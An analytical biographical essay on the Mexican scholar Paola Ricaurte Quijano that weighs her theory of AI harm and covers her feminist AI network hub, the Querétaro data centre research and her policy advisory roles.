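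These are good reasons to distrust both systems, though neither case, as Ricaurte Quijano tells it, includes a jobseeker who lost work or a family that the program wrongly flagged. She documents weak protection against harm. Her claim about the United States is harder to support with these cases. Microsoft's role in Brazil shows dependence on an American company, but other evidence, such as trade pressure or diplomatic lobbying, would be needed to show that the US government was exercising power through it. Ricaurte Quijano tends to treat companies and governments as close partners. In October 2024 she told El País that large technology companies are allies of authoritarian governments. In a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Paola Ricaurte, researcher* (2024), she said that a few leaders control the debate about AI, so that governments and citizens "continue to be clients".

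### Harm beyond bias

Ricaurte opens *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (2025), published in *Teknokultura*, with the song "Computer" by Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from Cahuita, Costa Rica. In the song, Ferguson tells how the government took away his pension because a computer had reported that he had a lot of money and property. He knew the machine was wrong and said so in public, but he could not get the decision reversed. Ricaurte counts his lost income as economic harm and his reduced chance of a better life as social harm. She also identifies epistemic harm, which concerns knowledge, because the system was opaque and institutional barriers kept him from reclaiming his rights.

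The song is the article's only evidence for the case. Ricaurte does not date the case, name the office that stopped the pension or explain what the computer did. The computer may have held an ordinary database with a wrong entry, and nothing in the lyrics suggests that AI was involved. The lyrics are more useful for showing how the people involved behaved. Ferguson sings "And the officials they all agree", which is close to what Ricaurte means by automation displacing responsibility.

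She uses the case to argue that most discussion of AI harm is too narrow. Researchers usually look for bias in training data that leaves some groups out, or in finished systems that treat some groups worse when institutions use them. Ricaurte accepts that both happen, but objects that they draw attention to the system alone, when AI is a sociotechnical assemblage that combines code, data and hardware with labour, institutions, rules and habits. She shares this criticism with Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang, who asked in the title of a 2022 article why people talk about bias when they mean power.

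Ricaurte Quijano therefore looks for harm at three scales. The macro scale is the world system, where she sees American companies and their government using AI to consolidate economic and military power. The meso scale covers countries and institutions. States in the majority world adopt systems that run on infrastructure owned mostly by American firms, which weakens their sovereignty but also benefits local elites. The micro scale covers individuals and communities, whose work, culture and sense of themselves may change slowly, without any single event they could complain about. A programme that passes a test for bias can still do damage at another scale, for example if cooling its data centre dries up a village's wells.

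This improves on an analysis of bias alone, but bias remains the part of the account with the clearest mechanism. In Chile, records of poor families would lead to inflated estimates of risk. Ricaurte could reply that poor families appear so often in the records because the state watches them more closely, which is itself a matter of power, but an auditor would still find the problem by looking at the data.

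Ricaurte defines violence as the capacity to produce harm that results from unequal power. This definition makes her wider claim easier to assert than to test, because any ministry, bank or court with power over people has that capacity, as does AI used by governments and large companies. It remains open whether AI does more harm than the officials and paper files it replaces, since caseworkers also misjudge poor families and her articles don't compare the two.

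Responsibility has to cover all three scales as well. She borrows the term "response-ability" from Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher trained in physics. For Barad, beings are connected to one another, and responsibility means being able to respond to that connection and answer for the effects of one's actions. Ricaurte Quijano makes this fairly practical. Those who cause harm should identify it, acknowledge it quickly and publicly, explain when and how it happened and how far it went, and repair it. This duty extends from a system's design to its disposal, and it falls most heavily on governments and companies because they have the greatest power to do harm.

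When responsibility is shared, the usual danger is that everyone can pass it on to someone else. Ricaurte recognises this and says that actors bear different degrees of responsibility, but she does not explain how to divide responsibility for a particular harm among a ministry, a supplier and the foreign owner of a cloud service. Ferguson's case would have been simpler, because the pension office owed him an explanation, an appeal and probably his money, regardless of the state of the world system.

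### Inherent harm, regulation and community-built AI

In her conclusion, Ricaurte Quijano writes that the harm caused by hegemonic AI systems is "inherent" in them. Yet she also calls for regulation, and told Aguiar that ethical principles must be backed by binding law because companies rarely accept responsibility for damage voluntarily. She wants checks on funding, purchasing and suppliers, redress for people who are harmed, and permanent audits, because algorithms keep changing. This raises the question of what audits could achieve if the harm is inherent.

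There are two ways to reconcile the positions. Rules can reduce a harm that they cannot remove, as safety law reduces deaths in mines without making mining harmless. Alternatively, her criticism may apply only to "hegemonic" AI, meaning AI under its present owners and purposes, and the harm would lessen if those changed. The second reading fits most of her work better, but she does not always keep to it. In the 2025 article she writes that AI, created and used by the powerful, "is a technology for extermination". That sentence is hard to reconcile with the uses she listed for Aguiar, which include translation and medical imaging, or with her own use of DeepL to revise the article's English.

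A more serious difficulty is that she asks states for protection even though, in her account, they gain from automating control. In response, she calls for an organised civil society that puts pressure on governments, and for an alliance of Latin American countries, since each alone is too weak to face the companies. She also warns that countries that resist can face retaliation. Brazil has tried to build digital sovereignty, and according to Ricaurte Quijano, its opponents have accused it of authoritarianism and used financial, commercial and legal means against it.

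Other scholars of the region have called for a theory that pays more attention to what people do with technology. For *Subordinated by the Algorithm* (2023), Morales and Reilly worked with civic data organisations in five Latin American countries. They found harm to individuals and communities, as a theory of data colonialism would predict, but also concluded that researchers need to consider people's agency and the benefits of datafication. In *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024), Valente and Grohmann draw on older Latin American thought, including dependency theory and the work of the Black Brazilian feminist Lélia Gonzalez, for a more nuanced account than data colonialism provides. Both papers criticise the general framework, but their criticisms also apply to Ricaurte's articles on AI where she treats people mainly as targets. Ricaurte herself told Carrijo and Escosteguy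 that it can be very discouraging to see so much power in a few companies, and that she, Siles and Gómez-Cruz had written another article to address the old debate about social structures and people's freedom to act.

She puts most of her hope in AI that communities build for themselves, which she distinguishes from hegemonic AI. Her example for TecScience was a tool made with the Yaqui people of northern Mexico to monitor their territory, especially its water. Such a project has a different purpose and different people in charge, but the rest of the assemblage may be much the same. Even a small project needs chips, electricity and often a foreign company's servers, all of which she counts among the sources of harm.

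The artist Ameera Kawash shares Ricaurte's aims but is less hopeful. In Global Voices' *What does decolonising AI really mean?* (2025), she favours small, carefully made datasets but says the method cannot grow to the size of commercial AI. She suspects that machine learning in its current form may leave little room for decolonial practice. She still thinks it is worth working with universities and cultural centres on training data, because that deals with one layer of the problem. By Ricaurte's theory, a community tool built on commercial hardware would also be a partial change, though it might be the part that matters most to the people who depend on the water.

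## Feminist AI projects, policy committees and current roles

Since 2021 Ricaurte has helped fund the community-built AI she places her hope in. She leads the Latin American and Caribbean hub of the Feminist AI Research Network, which funds women-led teams to develop new tools. She also works at a university, takes part in several activist projects and sits on international committees.

### Posts at the end of 2026

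Ricaurte is a full professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey, according to her current Berkman Klein Center profile. *Keynote Talk*, the notice for her lecture at the AMW 2024 data management workshop, lists her as an associate professor, so she was promoted after it appeared, though the exact date is unclear. Tecnológico de Monterrey's undated staff page also lists her as an associate professor and is probably out of date.

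She remains a faculty associate at Harvard, where she coordinates the FemTech Futures working group with Mayo Fuster, who studies digital commons, and Catherine D'Ignazio, who co-wrote *Data Feminism*. The group discusses how forces ranging from geopolitics to everyday relationships shape technology, and how the people who make technology can look after one another. Ricaurte also takes part in a group on race, technology and media led by Jenny Korn and Roslyn Satchel.

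### The feminist AI hub

The Feminist AI Research Network is part of the A+ Alliance and receives support from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public agency. TecScience credits Ricaurte with coordinating the whole network, but the alliance's notice, *Our fa+ir colleague is on TIME's TIME100 AI of 2025*, calls her a co-founder of the network and the leader of one regional hub. The alliance's narrower description is more reliable and matches how a colleague introduced her at a United Nations forum in IGF's *Global Tour of Feminist AI* (2022).

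In the first phase, from 2021 to 2024, teams worked in six-month stages. They began with a scientific paper that described a community's need and proposed a way to meet it, so a weak idea could fail before anyone had spent much money on software. Teams that continued looked for partners and built a prototype, starting with a paper mock-up that they discussed with future users. They then ran a pilot.

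In its *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023), the A+ Alliance invited proposals for policies and prototypes concerned with automated decisions. A policy could deal with government purchasing, transparency laws or the auditing of algorithms. A prototype team had to include a social scientist, a technologist and community organisers, and needed a municipality that would test the tool, or at least a plan to work with one. Involving a municipality gave a tool some chance of being useful beyond the research project, but it also made the teams depend on the kind of institution that Ricaurte criticises elsewhere. The Costa Rica Institute of Technology, which has no connection with her employer, helped manage the funds, according to *Challenges and results* (2025), a conference paper about the institute's role.

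One of the two funded tools from Argentina is AymurAI, which the feminist organisation Data Género developed with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. It addresses the same shortage of data on violence against women that Ricaurte had found in Mexico. IDRC describes two functions. The program finds relevant facts in rulings on gender-based violence while protecting people's identities, and publishes them online after a member of the court's staff checks them. It also removes identifying details from whole rulings so that the court can publish the text.

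The involvement of court staff suggests that AymurAI is more than a laboratory demonstration, although one court is a small part of a country's justice system. The tool can count only cases that reach a judge, so in Mexico, where few crimes are reported and investigated, a similar tool would miss most of the violence. It could still show how judges treat the cases they hear, which a map compiled from newspaper reports cannot.

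The second tool, E.D.I.A., comes from Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights foundation, and helps people without programming skills look for stereotypes in language technology. These systems represent words as lists of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. A user can place a word on two scales at once, such as female to male and fat to skinny, and see which combination the system associates with it. According to the A+ Alliance's *FAIR Executive Summary 2021-2024* (2025), the pilot team was training 500 Argentine high school teachers to use the tool and teach it in class. The team also wanted to build a dataset of stereotypes found in Argentina. The project won an infrastructure award from Mozilla's Data Futures Lab in 2024.

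E.D.I.A. is a tool for finding bias, and Ricaurte argued in 2025 that research on AI harm focuses too much on bias. It addresses part of her criticism because teachers and pupils can decide which stereotypes matter instead of accepting a list from a foreign laboratory. But they cannot use it to find out who owns an AI system or what its data centres consume.

It is unclear whether the water-monitoring tool made with the Yaqui people was also a hub project. Ricaurte described it to TecScience as the work of "one project in Mexico", but she did not name its makers or mention the network.

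Ricaurte Quijano wrote the final report on the hub's first phase, which records its activities and the projects it supported. The report is a useful inventory, but she led the hub, so it is not an independent assessment of its results. The second phase runs from 2025 to 2027, and the hub plans to award 500,000 US dollars of IDRC money over two years, or about 250,000 dollars a year for the whole region. The hub takes some of its methods from the design justice movement, which wants the people affected by a design to lead it, and from Design from the Margins, an approach that starts with the users most at risk. Local teams can choose which problems to work on, but they still depend on a foreign funder to continue.

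### Tecnoafecciones and Tramas

Tecnoafecciones, another of her projects, is about people's relationship with the technology they already have. The Berkman Klein Center says that Ricaurte developed it in 2024 with Sursiendo, a feminist digital rights organisation in Mexico. The name comes from the 2020 hackfeminist booklet, which came out of a gathering that Sursiendo had helped to organise. The project seems to have taken up the booklet's theme in workshops, teaching materials and public campaigns about the social and environmental effects of technology.

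The name plays on two Spanish words, *afectos* (feelings) and *afectaciones* (effects, often harmful). In the booklet, Ricaurte Quijano and colleagues describe technologies as relationships instead of objects. Nadia Cortés, who wrote the opening chapters, argues that people who think of themselves only as users lose sight of where a device comes from and where it goes when they throw it away. She wants them to recover that connection and take responsibility together, without guilt or the assumption that individual choices will be enough. This is a good basis for a workshop, but it puts little pressure on manufacturers. In her 2025 article, Ricaurte Quijano places the heaviest duty on companies and governments.

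In 2023 Ricaurte and a group of activists, most of them old friends, launched the Feminist Decolonial Coalition for Digital and Environmental Justice to connect people who defend digital rights with those who defend land and water. According to Coding Rights' *Launch of the TRAMAS platform*, its members come from Mexico, Brazil and Chile and include Joana Varon and Mariana Tamari of Coding Rights, Paz Peña of the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación, Jes Ciacci of Sursiendo and Loreto Bravo. Bravo guided the research for their joint project, Tramas (roughly, "weaves"), which published four case studies. The Green Screen Coalition, which funds work on technology and the environment, paid for most of the project.

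Tamari and Varon studied industrial farming in Brazil and argue that drones, AI and big data have disguised deforestation and land seizures there. Peña and Cecilia Ananías wrote about Penco, a Chilean town whose residents oppose a mine for rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. Ciacci and Sofía Enciso went to El Salto, an industrial town near Guadalajara in Mexico, where a collective called Un Salto de Vida has resisted pollution for 20 years. The fourth study, by Ricaurte and Teresa Roldán Soria, is about data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro.

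The coalition traces all four conflicts to the same colonial logic. Industry in El Salto began in the nineteenth century with a hydroelectric plant and textile factories, long before the electronics companies arrived. That history supports Ricaurte's view that new technology extends old patterns of extraction. But it also makes it hard to say how much of the damage comes from digital technology, and anyone trying to clean up the river would need to know which factories were polluting it.

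### The data centres of Querétaro

Querétaro is a small state in central Mexico and the country's main location for data centres, the buildings full of servers that store and process data. In their study "It's not drought, it's plunder", Ricaurte and Roldán Soria connect the industry's growth with several decades of policy, including the privatisation of state companies, financial deregulation and free trade agreements. They argue that the government's promises of industrial progress play down the effects on local people, especially indigenous communities and groups that defend the water supply.

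Ricaurte also wrote *Infraestructuras de la desigualdad* (Infrastructures of Inequality), a report on data centres in Mexico. It was one of three sources for *La huella que dejan las nubes* (The Footprint of the Clouds), an Oxfam discussion paper by Bajo Erro, Pérez de la Mora and Félix López (2025) that compares Querétaro with Aragón in Spain. The paper uses her description of data centres as the factories of the digital economy. It also describes a common pattern in how the industry arrives. Companies and officials first promise investment and jobs. The authorities then adapt laws and taxes, or use existing powers, to help the companies settle. After that, the real costs of operating the data centres stay hidden from the public.

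They say the centres bring few jobs because the skilled research happens elsewhere, while the noise and the demand for water and power stay local. They cite an estimate that a very large data centre can use almost 19 million litres of water a day, about as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. In Aragón, planned data centres and hydrogen projects could together multiply electricity demand by 6 to 15. These figures show what is possible but do not measure what the centres in Querétaro use.

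Bajo Erro and colleagues also report that research commissioned by Oxfam México, probably Ricaurte's, linked the recent construction in Mexico to President Trump's plans for technological dominance. They cite the American AI Action Plan, which acknowledges that conditions in the United States slow construction there. But the plan's main remedy is faster permits in the United States, so it is weak evidence of a strategy for Mexico. Microsoft also opened its Querétaro data centres in 2024, before the plan existed. The older trade and industrial policies described in the Tramas study better explain at least the industry's arrival.

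The most serious problem is the lack of information about how much water data centres use. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that the Querétaro government exempts data centres in industrial parks from environmental impact reports, which would usually state their water needs. Voceras de la Madre Tierra (Spokeswomen for Mother Earth), a small volunteer group, asked the government how much water it had allocated to the data centres and received no answer. Roldán Soria, Ricaurte's co-author, has faced death threats and online harassment over this activism.

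Ricaurte repeated the complaint in a July 2026 interview with The Maybe, a technology policy organisation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Global fight against technocolonialism* (2026) quotes a passage in which she says that the companies have free land, with the government's help, and that nobody asked them for an environmental impact assessment. The exemption that Context describes would explain why nobody asked for one, at least for centres inside industrial parks. She also says that citizens do not know how much water or energy the centres use.

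This makes the claim in the Querétaro study's title hard to prove. If only the companies and the government know how much water the data centres consume, nobody else can say how much the centres contribute to the shortage. The charge of plunder could still be fair if it is about who gets water during a drought and who decides. The state could settle much of the argument by publishing its water allocations. It should bear more of the burden of proof because it has the figures and the residents do not.

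In 2026 Ricaurte launched the Latin America Data Center Observatory to investigate and monitor such effects across the region. The Berkman Klein Center calls it the first regional initiative of its kind and says it brings together academics, activists, artists, environmentalists and communities. Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar, funds it. The Center lists no findings from the observatory, and neither the Tramas study nor the report for Oxfam appeared under the observatory's name. Comparable figures on water, electricity and land from several countries would be an advance on the single cases Ricaurte has relied on so far.

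### Advice to governments

Ricaurte has worked since 2020 with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts that now operates within the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. According to TecScience, Mexico was the only member from the Global South when she joined, and Brazil and Argentina came later. However, India was also a founding member in June 2020. She may have meant that Mexico was the only founder from Latin America. Most of the 15 founders were rich countries, which still supports her broader complaint about unequal representation. She told TecScience that such imbalances let the countries that build and control the technology, above all the United States, set the agenda.

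Her main work for the partnership is *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2024 with a separate guide to putting it into practice. She co-led the project, according to FutureEverything's *Paola Ricaurte*, and produced the report with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Substantive equality means equality in people's actual circumstances, whereas formal equality means only that the same rules apply to everyone. An online welfare service that treats all applicants alike would meet the formal standard but not the substantive one if many poor women could not use it because they had no internet connection.

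Irais reports that the project team carried out more than 200 interviews over two years. Ricaurte summed up the team's central recommendation for TIME magazine by saying that governments cannot make policy on these systems without working with the communities most affected by them. The recommendation does not cover what should happen when a community rejects a system, so a ministry could consult widely and then buy it anyway. Ricaurte's colleagues on the Decolonial AI Manyfesto had insisted on a right to refuse.

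She belongs to two UNESCO expert groups, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders and Women for Ethical AI. In 2024 she was also a member of the expert group on carrying out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, according to AMW 2024. Her main policy contributions, according to the Berkman Klein Center, include a 2024 UNESCO study on AI and gender, a forthcoming report on AI and inequalities, and a recommendation for an AI policy in Mexico centred on human rights.

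There is little sign so far that governments have acted on this advice. The Berkman Klein Center names no law, budget or ministry that changed because of it, and neither do the A+ Alliance and Irais when they praise the GPAI report. Such expert groups cannot bind anyone, and their influence may take years to appear or may shape a law without being credited. Ricaurte's own view of what governments gain from these systems is another reason for doubt. Her activism and committee work depend on each other because a recommendation has more effect when an organised group presses a government to follow it.

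### TIME100 AI and interviews

TIME put Ricaurte on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in August 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's *TIME100 AI 2025* (2025) notes that Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher on data privacy, was also on the list. TIME listed Ricaurte among the Thinkers, whom Irais describes as people who question the technology industry and propose alternatives. Ricaurte, who calls herself a "network-weaver", told Irais that the recognition was "the result of a collective effort by many people" in Mexico and Latin America. Almost everything TIME praised, including the Manyfesto, Tierra Común and the feminist AI network, was joint work.

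She told TIME that the Global South supplies land, labour and resources to an industry that turns data into products for sale, and that "in a way, nothing has changed in the international division of labor". This view is closer to her own 2019 argument than to Couldry and Mejias's idea of a new phase of colonialism. Her comments on Querétaro in 2026 concern particular land, permits and water supplies, so they are narrower and easier to check than her remark to El País about technology companies and authoritarian governments.

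According to both Irais and TecScience, she would like indigenous communities to have their own datasets and technologies so that they can protect their languages and knowledge. In TecScience she says they should have their own licences too. The Tecnoafecciones booklet, for example, has a licence that lets readers share it if they credit the authors and keep the same conditions, but forbids capitalist use. A community could put similar terms on recordings of its language. To enforce them, it would have to discover that a company had trained a model on the recordings, and then find the money to go to court.
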